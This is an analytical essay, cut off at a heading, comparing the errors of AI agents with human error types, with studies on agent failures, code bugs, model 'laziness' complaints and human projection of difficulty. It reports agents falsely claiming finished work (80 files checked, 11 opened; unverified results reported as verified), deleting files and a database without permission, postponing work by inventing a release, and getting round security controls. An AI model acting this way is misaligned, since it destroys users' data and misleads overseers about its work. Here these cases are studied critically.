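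Early errors don't look like those of a worker tired after a long day. But part of the pattern comes from the method of locating the decisive error. More later steps depend on an early error, so it is more likely to decide the outcome even if errors are spread evenly. A run that can no longer succeed may also continue for many steps, which makes the decisive error appear earlier as a share of the whole run. In the terminal study, 71 per cent of successful runs also contained at least one error, from which the agent recovered.

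In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that in software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0 per cent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 per cent of the time after a wrong one. In other computer work, the figures were 5.3 and 58.1 per cent. Some of this difference must come from the mix of tasks. Hard tasks contain more wrong steps than easy ones, so wrong steps would tend to occur together even if none caused the next.

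The researchers had language models sort the errors into fresh ones and ones that followed from an earlier error. The share of fresh errors fell from 58 per cent in the first third of a run to 39 per cent in the last. The number of fresh errors may not have fallen, because if the last third contained twice as many errors as the first, it would have 78 fresh ones for every 58 in the first.

An early error does the most damage when nobody notices it. Agents noticed their first mistake without the help of an error message in only about one run in seven. In software engineering, they solved 72 per cent of the tasks on which they had made a mistake, compared with 19 per cent in other computer work. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to software tests, which expose errors even when the agent misses them in its reasoning. People also depend on such signals, and Norman gives examples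 of slips that went unnoticed because nothing looked wrong.

Wang, Wen and colleagues found that evidence contradicting the error appeared before the final failure in 72 per cent of failed runs. In 88 per cent of those runs, no agent acted on it. One agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified.

### Forgotten instructions and human lapses

Some of these failures look like human lapses. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (April 2026), Wang, Bai and colleagues sorted failures from more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Their seven categories include planning errors, early errors that accumulate and "catastrophic forgetting", in which an agent breaks a rule that is still in its context. In one example, a user tells an agent never to touch the payments section of a database, and the agent later proposes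 deleting an index there.

The agent still has the instruction in its context, so it is more like a worker who overlooks a note on the desk than a person who forgets an instruction and may have no copy of it. The researchers use a separate category, "memory limitation", for instructions that have been cut from the context to make room. The agent can't recover those unless it finds them elsewhere, whereas a person may remember a forgotten task hours later.

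Wang, Bai and colleagues describe forgetting as mainly a problem of long tasks. But an agent has to be in a long run to break an early rule late, so a higher count of these failures in long runs does not by itself show that its memory is declining. The labels are also uncertain, because two experts agreed only moderately well on 40 runs (kappa = 0.61) and a language model labelled the rest.

The terminal study gives shares for each cause of failure. The right-hand column applies the terms for human error to its categories.

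| Cause of the decisive error | Share | Nearest human error |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on an unchecked assumption | 30.7% | Mistake |
| Lack of knowledge | 24.0% | Novice's mistake |
| Ignoring or forgetting a requirement | 14.9% | Lapse, if forgotten |
| Sound strategy, poor execution | 8.8% | Slip, or lack of skill |
| Obstacle outside the agent | 8.8% | None |
| Misreading output | 4.4% | Slip or mistake |
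| Continuing despite contrary evidence | 4.1% | Mistake |
| Acting before basic checks | 3.7% | Lapse, if the check was forgotten |
| Other | 0.6% | Unclear |

Even if every ignored requirement and skipped check were a lapse, lapses would account for less than a fifth of the decisive errors, while mistakes account for well over half. The website built in the wrong folder resembles Norman's mode errors, in which someone does what would be right in a different situation, but the study counts such cases as errors of knowledge or belief. These labels describe how the failures look. None of the studies tested whether a reminder or a pause affects them as it would a person's lapses.

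An observer can also blame an agent for something it did not do. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 runs in one widely used collection. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The collection's human annotators blamed one of the other agents in 21 of those 25 runs.

### The missing human runs

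All four classifications cover only agents. METR had recordings of people at work and could have classified their failures by the same scheme, but Kwa and colleagues classified only agent failures, from 63 runs. GPT-4's most common failure was repeating an action that had already failed (12 of 31 runs), while o1's was abandoning the task or submitting an answer without checking it (16 of 32). People also gave up, but without a common classification we can't compare how often or why they did so with the agents.

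The closest comparison between models and people used a few real repairs to METR's own software. Contractors often didn't know the tools involved, which might also be true of a newcomer. The models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of the project. One job, which required short comments in ten files, took a member of staff less than five minutes and a contractor about an hour and a half. The models failed it in all 30 attempts.

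*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared 48 people with four agent systems on the same 16 work tasks. The agents wrote programs for nearly all the tasks, even when they had tools for clicking and typing as a person would. Working this way changes which errors are possible. Someone copying 500 rows by hand may skip one, while a program with a wrong rule may get every row wrong in the same way.

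## Coding errors and complaints of lazy models in everyday use

Agents do much of their work by writing programs, so many of the errors their users see are faults in code. Researchers can collect code in far larger quantities than recorded runs. They can see from the code what is wrong with a program, but seldom what caused the error.

### Matched human and model code

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, took 787,562 functions (small, self-contained parts of a program) that people had written in Python, Java and C for public projects. They gave three models each function's docstring (a short description of what it does) and signature (its name and inputs), and had them write the rest. Every human function then had three counterparts meant to do the same job. The models, all weak by current standards, were DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and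 an OpenAI model (GPT-3.5 for Python and Java, gpt-oss-20B for C).

The researchers then checked the code with static analysers, which look for suspicious patterns without running the program. The models' functions were about half as long as the human ones and had different faults. Human code in Java, for example, drew many warnings for being too complicated. The models more often left an input unused. In C, unused inputs accounted for 7.8 per cent of the warnings about human code, 11.8 per cent for gpt-oss, 22.1 per cent for Qwen and 31.5 per cent for DeepSeek.

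An unused input may reflect missing information rather than carelessness. The models had only a description and a list of inputs, while the human author knew the rest of the project and what each input was for. The study did not test whether programmers with equally little information would also leave inputs unused.

The choice of rules also affects whether human or model code looks more careless. In Python, 202,259 of the 429,247 warnings about human code were for using parts of an object that its author had marked as internal, which programmers often do deliberately. Based on the average length of the functions, human code had about 11.8 warnings per 100 lines and GPT-3.5's code had 9.5. Without the warnings about internal parts, human code had 6.2 and GPT-3.5's code had 9.2.

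Some of the models' failures could be mistaken for a beginner's syntax errors. In C, analysers could not parse 9.5 per cent of Qwen's functions, many of which were malformed or incomplete. The researchers had limited each answer to 512 tokens, which may have cut some off. In Python, 7.3 per cent of DeepSeek's answers counted as incorrect, but nearly all of these were empty.

A newer model's faults were much closer to those in human code. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, wrote 600 functions for tasks on which code from at least two of the older models had drawn several warnings. Its functions were nearly as long as the human ones in Python and Java, and about four-fifths as long in C. They drew 933 warnings about defects, compared with 947 for the human versions, in similar categories. But 30.2 per cent of Claude's functions had at least one security weakness, compared with 22.7 per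 cent of the human ones. The excess of unused inputs and boilerplate may therefore be typical of older, smaller models rather than of language models in general. The human functions were public, so some may have been in Claude's training data.

### Kinds of bugs, and those that students make

Static analysis can't determine whether a function does what it is meant to do, so it usually misses a forgotten edge case. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) instead classified faulty programs written by three early models. The table shows what share of each model's faulty programs fell into three of the paper's categories.

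| Type of bug | CodeGen | PanGu-Coder | Codex | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed edge case | 5.6% | 19.9% | 23.5% | 15.3% |
| Use of something that doesn't exist | 5.1% | 14.9% | 10.5% | 9.6% |
| "Silly mistake" | 14.7% | 4.3% | 7.8% | 9.6% |

Misreading the task was another category of error. A typical silly mistake was an if/else statement with the same instruction in both branches, which is rare in human code, according to the study. Silly mistakes and syntax errors were most common in CodeGen's programs, while Codex, a stronger model, most often missed an edge case. These comparisons use shares of the faulty programs, so they don't show that Codex missed more edge cases overall.

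*What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* (2024) also found wrong boundary checks, missing definitions and misuse of existing functions. One program tried to sort a tuple, a type of list that Python programs can't change. Many beginners make this error. The study classified each program by its first error, because a model's early code influences what it writes next.

Neither study had students solve the same tasks. The largest collection of student errors comes from Altadmri and Brown, who identified 18 kinds in 37 million attempts to compile Java programs (translate them into a form the computer can run). *Synthetic Students* (2024) lists some of them, such as mismatching parentheses or using = (which assigns a value) instead of == (which compares two values). The lists of student and model errors overlap on syntax errors, but students compile unfinished work to find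 out what is wrong with it, whereas the models in these studies submitted final answers. Students also miss edge cases and misread tasks, but programs with these errors usually compile, so the errors would be largely absent from compilation records.

*Synthetic Students* had GPT-4 plant 375 bugs in five Java programs to compare with student errors. Like the simulated students' mistakes, these bugs were made on request.

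### The December hypothesis

In late 2023, users complained that ChatGPT was refusing tasks or giving shortened answers. Some suggested that it had learned from its training text that people do less work in December. OpenAI, quoted in Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?*, said the change was unintentional and that it was looking into a fix.

Rob Lynch, a product manager, tested whether GPT-4 Turbo writes shorter answers when told it is December. He gave it the same programming task many times, telling it that it was May in half of the prompts and December in the other half. Willison quotes average lengths of 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, with 477 answers in each group. A difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

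But the effect was small, at about 5 per cent. If the lengths followed a bell curve, Lynch's figures would imply that a random December answer was shorter than a random May answer about 59 per cent of the time, instead of 50 per cent if the date made no difference. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports that Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, objected that the lengths did not follow a bell curve. With samples this large, that objection matters less than Lynch's use of one task and only two months, which could not show whether December was unusual. CIO Dive reports that some users had trouble reproducing the result.

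Length is also a poor measure of effort, because a shorter program may be just as complete. Even if the December effect were reliable, it would be closer to imitation of how people write in December. It would not be tiredness, because changing the date in the prompt would remove it at once, and a tired person doesn't recover when told a different date.

Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley had reported in July 2023 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had become worse at some tasks. The complaints could therefore have come from an unintended effect of an update rather than a seasonal pattern, but OpenAI did not establish a cause in its public reply.

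### Hurrying near the context limit

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. In September 2025 Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reported that it had rebuilt Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kellogg (2025), in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, describes two of the reasons. The model kept track of the length of its context and summarised aggressively near the end, and it wrote notes to files. Kellogg suspected that Anthropic had trained these habits into it. According to fischerafael's *The model that learned to worry*, Cognition also found that the model took shortcuts and finished tasks early when it appeared to be running out of room. It consistently underestimated how much room it had left, often giving a precise but wrong figure.

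Anthropic saw the same behaviour, which some people call "context anxiety". *Scaling Managed Agents* says the company responded by clearing the context and starting afresh. Another Anthropic engineering post explains that summarising the earlier conversation was not enough for Sonnet 4.5, which needed a new context and a structured handover note.

The rushed ending seems to depend at least partly on the model's estimate of the room left in its context window, whereas fatigue depends on the work already done. A supervisor might still take it for fatigue, because it comes late in a long job. Starting a new session can't show which factor is responsible, because it removes the earlier text and frees up room at the same time. Cognition's remedy is a better test, because it gave the model access to a million-token window, which adds room without removing any text. If the rushing stops, the model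 is more like someone hurrying to meet a deadline they have misremembered than someone who is tired.

But summarising also frees up room, and in Anthropic's tests it did not reliably prevent early finishes, so the expected limit may not be the whole cause. Going by these posts, neither company reported how often the model finished early under each condition. A summary by yx-yan says the problem had largely gone by Claude Opus 4.6. A habit that disappears between versions is more likely to come from training than from long work itself.

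### The Claude Code audit of April 2026

In April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, complained on GitHub that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. According to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*, Claude wrote the report attached to the complaint. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), a version of the report with the same figures, covers 6,852 sessions between 30 January and 1 April, apparently all from one developer's work.

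The figures look like those of a worker who has started to cut corners. Claude read 6.6 files per edit until 12 February, but only 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of its edits made to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2 to 33.7 per cent. In 17 days, a script stopped Claude 173 times from quitting early or asking whether to continue.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. According to the report, the script never intervened before 8 March, but the developer wrote it because of the new behaviour, so it may not have existed early enough to intervene. The breakdowns of the 173 cases add up to 149 by type and 176 by date. The developer's work had also changed, from one to three sessions at a time in February to ten or more in March, across more projects.

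The fall in the number of files Claude read per edit is harder to dismiss, and most of it came before March. The number was 5.2 in the week of 9 February and 2.8 the following week. The report attributes the fall to reduced reasoning, and estimates that the typical length of reasoning had fallen by 67 per cent by late February.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied as bcherny that one change blamed in the report had only hidden the reasoning from users, without reducing it. He confirmed two other changes. From 9 February, Claude chose how long to reason on each turn, and in early March Anthropic lowered the default effort setting from high to medium. The 9 February change fits the timing of that month's drop. But the typical length of reasoning would also fall if Claude reasoned less only on easy turns, so the estimate alone doesn't show that it reasoned less on hard problems.

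Others suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company denied degrading its models to cope with demand. The developer's report tested a related rumour, that Claude did worse during US working hours. In March, Claude's estimated reasoning was actually about 18 per cent shorter outside those hours, although it varied greatly from hour to hour. The comparison did not control for which tasks the developer ran at which times.

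### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The last column of the table gives what a supervisor might conclude about a person who behaved the same way.

| Change | In effect (2026) | What users saw | Likely verdict on a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April | Less intelligent work | Lazy |
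| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool | Tired |
| Instruction to write very short messages | 16 to 20 April | Worse code | Impatient |

To save time, the software was meant to delete Claude's older reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The session history still included what Claude had done, but less and less of its reasoning for doing it.

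A long pause in using Claude Code therefore triggered symptoms that a supervisor would expect rest to cure in a person. These errors resembled a human lapse more closely than most of the other cases did, because the information really was missing, but the remedy was to correct the software.

The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, erratic decline. Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first. The bug had passed several reviews by people and by software, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. The instruction about short messages had also passed weeks of testing. Its effect appeared only in a broader set of tests, one of which showed a drop of 3 per cent.

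Anthropic's explanation doesn't cover everything in the audit. None of the three changes had happened by mid-February, when most of the fall in reading took place. The instruction about short messages came two weeks after the audit's data ended, so it can't have caused the behaviour recorded there, although later press coverage linked the two. The default setting also can't explain why Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, found Claude "extremely sloppy" even after telling it to use maximum effort. The bug was active for much of that period and may have been responsible.

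Cherny found another possible cause in five transcripts from a user who had set effort to high. According to Cherny, Claude did no reasoning on the turns where it invented details, such as a version number and a list of software packages, while the turns with long reasoning were correct. This evidence is more specific than a general impression of laziness because it links particular errors to a lack of reasoning on the same turn, but it doesn't prove that the missing reasoning caused them. A test would need to repeat the same turns with a fixed amount of reasoning, which users could also set as a temporary remedy.

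### The complaints of July 2026

*Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) collects further cases. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described a user who had given Claude Code 80 files to check and correct. Claude reported finishing all 80 but had opened only 11. Other users complained that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 deleted files without permission. One of them, Matt Shumer, was running it with fewer safety restrictions than usual, and it deleted almost everything on his computer. Another developer lost a production database after the model ran tests that erased the data. OpenAI acknowledged the problems and said it was working on them.

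The word "lazy" fits the unopened files but not the deletions, where the models did more than their users wanted. Even for the files, the explanation depends on which 11 Claude opened. If they were the first 11, it may have stopped early, but if they were scattered through the list, it may have been sampling or choosing files by name. Either way, falsely reporting that the work was done is a separate fault. A tired clerk who stops after 11 files and says so does not mislead the employer.

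Two experts gave Nolan explanations based on training. Yoshua Bengio called such behaviour reward hacking, in which a model finds an easier way to score well than doing the task as intended, and also pointed to pressure to save computing power. Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon, argued that human graders had rewarded long answers, which are expensive, and that developers then made models too brief. Both explanations are plausible, but neither expert tested them on these cases. Nolan also doesn't report how many similar jobs the agents completed properly, so the article can't show whether such failures were becoming more common.

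### Asking a model why it failed

Users sometimes settle the question by asking the model. In the audited sessions, Claude called its own work "lazy and wrong" and said it had rushed, but only after the developer had criticised the work. In the experiment by Do and colleagues, models playing students abandoned their answers after almost any criticism, so a model's agreement with an accusation is weak evidence that the accusation is right. In a note added to the audit, Claude also wrote that it can't tell from the inside whether it is reasoning deeply.

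O'Reilly published a developer's account of spending a month telling a model not to postpone work to a nonexistent future release. When the developer asked what it meant by "carry-forward", the model replied that it had invented the release to put work off, and called the term "sleight-of-hand". Within a day it had postponed 11 of 15 corrections to a future release. A person might also confess to procrastinating and then do it again, but the model's confession didn't help the developer predict what it would do next.

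Users who reject one human explanation for a model's behavior may choose another. *Claude’s malicious compliance and normalization of deviance* describes a case in which Claude skipped an order to reread a file of instructions, and attributes it to "burnout" rather than laziness. If repeated orders were wearing the model out, it should skip them more often late in a session than early on, and less often in a fresh context. If it skips the order just as often in a new session, the wording of the order or the software around the model is a more likely cause.

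## Where people expect a model to fail

People call a model lazy to explain a failure that has already happened, but they also form expectations about where it will fail before they give it any work. These expectations affect what they delegate and what they check. If they expect the model to fail at what people find hard and succeed at what people find easy, they are projecting human difficulty onto it. Several experiments have tested whether people do this, including one with a model whose errors were unrelated to how hard the tasks were for people.

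### Judging ability from one answer

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) starts from the way examiners assess students. A student's chance of success rises with ability and falls with the difficulty of the task. Nearly everyone passes an easy task, so passing one reveals little about a student's ability, but failing one suggests that it is low.

Suppose half of all job applicants are strong and half are weak. Strong applicants get 98 per cent of easy tasks and 60 per cent of hard ones right, while weak applicants get 80 and 20 per cent right. An employer who sees a single result can work out the chance that the applicant is strong:

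| Result | Chance that the applicant is strong |
|---|---|
| Success on a hard task | 75% |
| Success on an easy task | 55% |
| Failure on a hard task | 33% |
| Failure on an easy task | 9% |

Now suppose that a strong language model fails 10 per cent of tasks and a weak one fails 40 per cent, regardless of how hard people find them. A failure on any task then lowers the chance that the model is strong from 50 to 20 per cent. An employer who judged the model like a human applicant would be too harsh when it failed an easy task and too lenient when it failed a hard one.

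Dreyfuss and Raux allow for partial projection:

perceived difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the model

At λ = 0 the observer knows what is hard for the model, and at λ = 1 the observer relies entirely on what is hard for people.

### A mathematics test

To measure projection, the researchers used 414 multiple-choice questions from international school mathematics tests. Adults recruited online answered the questions, and each question's human difficulty was the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, answered each question once in August 2023. It got 82 per cent right, compared with 67 per cent for people. It failed about one question in five at every level of human difficulty.

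Another 911 participants forecast how likely ChatGPT was to answer each question correctly, and a separate group of 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. For every 10 percentage points by which a question was harder for people, the forecast fell by 6.6 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants thus expected ChatGPT to do worse on questions that people find harder, giving it about a 90 per cent chance on the easiest and 65 per cent on the hardest, but its real success rate was about 80 per cent on both.

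The slope may be gentler for ChatGPT because participants thought it was better at mathematics than people are, rather than because they projected less. A strong student's results also fall less steeply as questions get harder, and among participants forecasting a person's answers, the most optimistic tenth produced almost the same slope as the ChatGPT group. However, participants had to solve each question before making a forecast, which may have drawn their attention to how hard they found it.

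In a further test, participants saw one of ChatGPT's answers and could then revise their forecast for a different, hard question. As expected, a success raised forecasts more if the question ChatGPT had answered was hard for people, and a failure lowered them more if it was easy. Difficulty mattered more for successes. A success on a hard question raised forecasts about 13 points more than a success on an easy one, while a failure on an easy question lowered them only about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

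GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and a current model would presumably get nearly all of these school questions right. Later studies of grid puzzles and word games also found that models tend to fail more on problems people find hard, though the correlations were only about 0.3 to 0.4. The experiment is therefore better evidence about people than about models, because it shows that people relied on human difficulty to predict the model's errors when it didn't help at all.

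### Decisions based on projection

Someone who fully projects human difficulty onto a model will tend to use it for everything or for nothing. They assume that a model that beats people at hard tasks has higher ability, and so should beat them at easy tasks too. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with two sets of questions. People got 78 per cent of the easy set and 23 per cent of the hard set right, while the AI got 66 per cent of both. The best choice was to use people for the easy set and the AI for the hard one.

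Participants practised on 60 questions, choosing a person or the AI to answer each one and seeing whether their choice succeeded. They then decided who should answer ten more questions from each of the two sets. One group saw an AI named Morgan, with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing. The other group saw an AI presented as a "black box". Participants who saw Morgan gave the AI both sets in 34 per cent of final decisions and made the best choice in 55 per cent. With the black box, those figures were 15 and 73 per cent.

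Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the fall in overuse amounts to about eleven people. An earlier sample of 309 also showed less overuse with the neutral presentation, but no more people made the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think those participants misjudged which set was harder, and the later sample had clearer labels. Participants also had little reason to look closely, because using the AI for everything would yield 13.2 right answers out of 20 on average, compared with 14.4 for the best choice.

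The researchers also ran a more realistic test with Dewey, a parenting website's chatbot, which matches each question to a stock of answers checked by people and sometimes picks the answer to a different question. They showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real exchanges, the first three useful and the last two useless. One group saw errors that a reasonable person might have made, and the other saw equally useless errors that hardly anyone would make. If a parent asked which brand of car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install the seat would be the first kind of error, and advice on brands of baby food would be the second.

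Trust fell 75 per cent further after the stranger errors. Of the people who saw those errors, 39 per cent chose a link to the chatbot over a list of articles, compared with 49 per cent of the other group. Over the next three weeks, 1.3 per cent of the first group (about 6 people) used the chatbot, compared with 3.3 per cent of the second (about 15). Dreyfuss and Raux consider the harsher judgement a mistake because most of Dewey's answers are useful. They didn't test whether chatbots that make strange errors also make more errors, which would partly justify the harsher judgement. Strange errors are at least easy to spot, since a parent who receives advice on baby food knows that something went wrong.

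### Generalising from one answer to another

When people see a language model answer one question, they change their expectations about only some other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgments about questions from 79 tasks, including law, arithmetic and logic puzzles. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants kept their original estimate, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and concentrated on those.

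BERT's predictions suggest that a wrong answer about chemistry was very likely to change people's expectations about a question on metabolism, while a right answer about a television comedy did not affect their expectations about arithmetic. They also suggest that a right answer to a simple question about colour did little to change people's expectations about chemistry, but a wrong answer did change them. Dreyfuss and Raux would predict this last pattern.

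If people generalise like this, a stronger model can do worse on the tasks they choose to give it. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user might use the first model only for arithmetic but trust the second with all mathematics. If the three kinds of question are equally common, the first model answers every question it is given correctly, while the second answers only two-thirds correctly.

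To look for this in real models, they compared eight models' answers with BERT's predictions of how confident people would have been in those answers. If b is the predicted confidence that an answer is right, then a right answer scores b and a wrong one scores α(1 − b), where α is the weight given to avoiding misplaced confidence. They divided each model's total by its maximum, so that the result falls between 0 and 1.

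With α = 1, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. With α = 99, which represents a user who relies on a model only when at least 99 per cent sure it is right, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a far weaker model, scored highest, at 0.392.

The reversal is smaller than it sounds. With α = 99, almost the whole score comes from wrong answers, so the figures mean that people would have given GPT-4's wrong answers about a 62 per cent chance of being right, on average, and Alpaca's about 61 per cent. Dividing by the maximum also removes nearly all the credit for making fewer errors, so GPT-4 could come last on this measure and still make fewer errors in use. The beliefs came from BERT, after a single observed answer, and nobody in the study deployed a model.

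Llama-2 70B correctly tracked one football player's position through a series of swaps, but failed on an almost identical question about a teammate. People who saw the first answer became more confident that the model would get the second question right, which would be reasonable if a person had answered.

### The intern analogy

The advice to treat a language model as an intern owes much to Ethan Mollick, a management professor at Wharton. *On-boarding your AI Intern*, from his newsletter One Useful Thing, recommends correcting the model "like you would a person", by pointing out its errors and asking for better work. Microsoft's *Why One Expert Says AI Is Like the World's Greatest Intern* repeats the analogy for a business audience. *The best intern on the team* (2025), from the business writer Seth Godin's blog, adds that a professional has to double-check all of an intern's work.

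Much of this is sound. Godin's rule doesn't require anyone to guess where the errors are. Willison (2026), a programmer, finds that a lot of management experience, such as communicating clearly and setting achievable goals, carries over to directing coding agents. Mollick also qualifies the analogy. In the newsletter, he calls the AI a "weirdly flawed entity" whose strengths and weaknesses the user has to discover. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Co-Intelligence*, he says that treating it like a person gets you "90% of the way there" but that it is still a software process.

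Comparing a model to an intern causes trouble because people apply what they know about interns to the model. A manager can usually assume that an intern who writes a good legal analysis can also copy the client's name correctly. An intern will probably remember a correction next week, whereas a model needs it in its context. Godin's intern also asks a lot of questions, and managers rely on those to find out what an intern doesn't understand.

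Models can fail to meet this last expectation. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 6,623 accounts of agents' failures from Reddit posts. In 4.2 per cent of them, an agent took a consequential step without asking, and one user remarked that a human colleague would have stopped to ask. In another 1.2 per cent, the agent asked when it should have carried on. People who post complaints are not a random sample, so these shares don't show how often either failure happens.

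None of these studies tested whether the word "intern" alone changes where people look for errors. The closest evidence is the experiment with Morgan and the black box, which varied several humanlike features at once. The effect of such descriptions may fade as people use a model. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), videos about language models changed what mental capacities people thought the models had, but less so among those who then used a model's answers to look up facts. That result doesn't show where people expect a model to fail.

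*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that researchers, too, may see a model answer like people on one task and expect its performance to carry over to related tasks as a person's would. They have spent years learning why human answers go wrong, but they need different intuitions for models.

### What people learn from experience

If projection only fills a gap in people's knowledge, it should fade as they see more of a model's work. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes an experiment that gave 240 people almost ideal conditions for learning. Participants worked with a simulated assistant on ten items each of grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures, and saw the correct answer after every item. The assistant was right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel planning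 and 90 per cent on questions about pictures.

They learned in the right direction but slowly. The researchers compared each change of belief with the change that Bayes' rule required:

change = (outcome − current belief) / (n + t)

Here the outcome is 100 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, t is the number of answers seen, and n is the strength of the person's initial belief. The researchers worked out n by asking people what they would believe after one right or one wrong answer. Someone who starts at 70 per cent with n = 9 and then sees an error should drop 7 points, to 63. Participants typically moved about half as far, which would leave this person at 66 or 67.

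Participants also carried confidence from one task to the next, starting about 3 points higher for every 10 points more confidence at the end of the previous task. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a departure from rationality because the tasks were unrelated. But participants knew they were dealing with the same assistant, and a system that does one job badly may well do others badly. The errors within each task were random, so the experiment tested whether people could learn how often the assistant failed, not whether they could predict which items it would fail.

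*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a clearer error pattern. Its 577 participants watched a tool make ten diagrams from written descriptions. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents for each success.

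Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 after failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had expected bids to fall more after failures on simple diagrams. People's ratings of how well AI would perform for them did fall slightly more after those failures, so people may have projected in their opinions without changing what they would pay.

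Average bids can't show whether participants learned where the tool failed. Someone who had learned that it failed on simple diagrams might bid less for those and more for complex ones, leaving the average unchanged. The pattern of failures was also unusually easy to see, because the diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty. Anthis and colleagues suggest that a hidden pattern would put people off more than an odd but obvious one. For example, people know what to expect from calculators even though calculators are nothing like people.

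Familiarity with AI may make a difference. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five failures on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones, while the others did not. The analysis compared people by how closely they follow AI, not by how much they use AI tools.

Regular users have far more experience, but they remember it selectively. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 people who often delegate work to agents. When asked for an example of a failure, only 36 described a specific one that fitted the study's definition, and their examples covered 14 of the study's 23 types of failure. When participants read short scenarios instead, between them they recognised all 23 types from experience. Thirteen of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology had encountered it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

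Participants tended to expect the failures they rated most serious to be the hardest to notice (a correlation of −0.61). Only five of 17, for example, had seen an agent get round a security control, though others may have missed it when it happened. Those who had experienced a type of failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than those who hadn't, perhaps because they had learned to handle it or had met only mild, obvious cases. The study left out simple failures of ability, such as being unable to solve a coding problem, so it can't show whether these users had stopped projecting difficulty.

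People also choose what experience they get with a model. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* describes an "abstention trap", in which users try a model only on tasks they already think are safe and so never discover what else it can do. Dreyfuss and Raux similarly conclude that people who don't use AI at all get no evidence that could correct their low opinion of it. They also show that if projection persists while AI improves, people adopt it too late and then use it for too many tasks.

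### Projection as a reasonable default

Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection a bias. Most users know little about how a model works or what was in its training text, but they know a lot about what people find hard. In one version of their theory, an observer combines that knowledge with a noisy impression of which tasks are hard for the model. The observer should give human difficulty more weight when that impression is noisier. Someone who ignored human difficulty and learned about each task separately would avoid false assumptions, but might take a very long time to learn anything useful.

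The defence depends on the correlation between how hard tasks are for people and how hard they are for the model. For GPT-3.5 on school mathematics, it was about zero, so projecting human difficulty onto the model could only mislead. With a correlation of 0.3, human difficulty deserves a small weight. A user should expect a task one standard deviation harder than average for people to be only about 0.3 standard deviations harder than average for the model. Human difficulty would then account for roughly 9 per cent (0.3²) of the variation in how hard tasks are for the model.

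A user who doesn't know what people find hard in some field can't reliably find out by asking a model. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports that larger models were not necessarily better at judging what students find difficult, and tended instead to agree with one another.

Projection can also mislead people about other people. Dreyfuss and Raux give the example of someone who makes basic grammatical errors in a second language. A native speaker may take these as a sign of poor education, because an educated native speaker would not make them.

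## What the findings mean for human review of model output

Some of the safeguards that Schneier and Sanders list depend on why people make errors. Casinos, for example, rotate their dealers because attention fades. Other safeguards, such as double-entry bookkeeping and counting the instruments after an operation, expose errors whatever their cause. Hospital staff who do the count will notice a missing clamp whether a colleague was tired, badly trained or distracted. These checks work for models almost unchanged. When Claude reported checking 80 files but had opened only 11, a log of opened files would have exposed the false report.

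Counts and automatic tests cover only what someone can specify in advance, so a person has to decide where to look for other errors.

### Checking the hard parts

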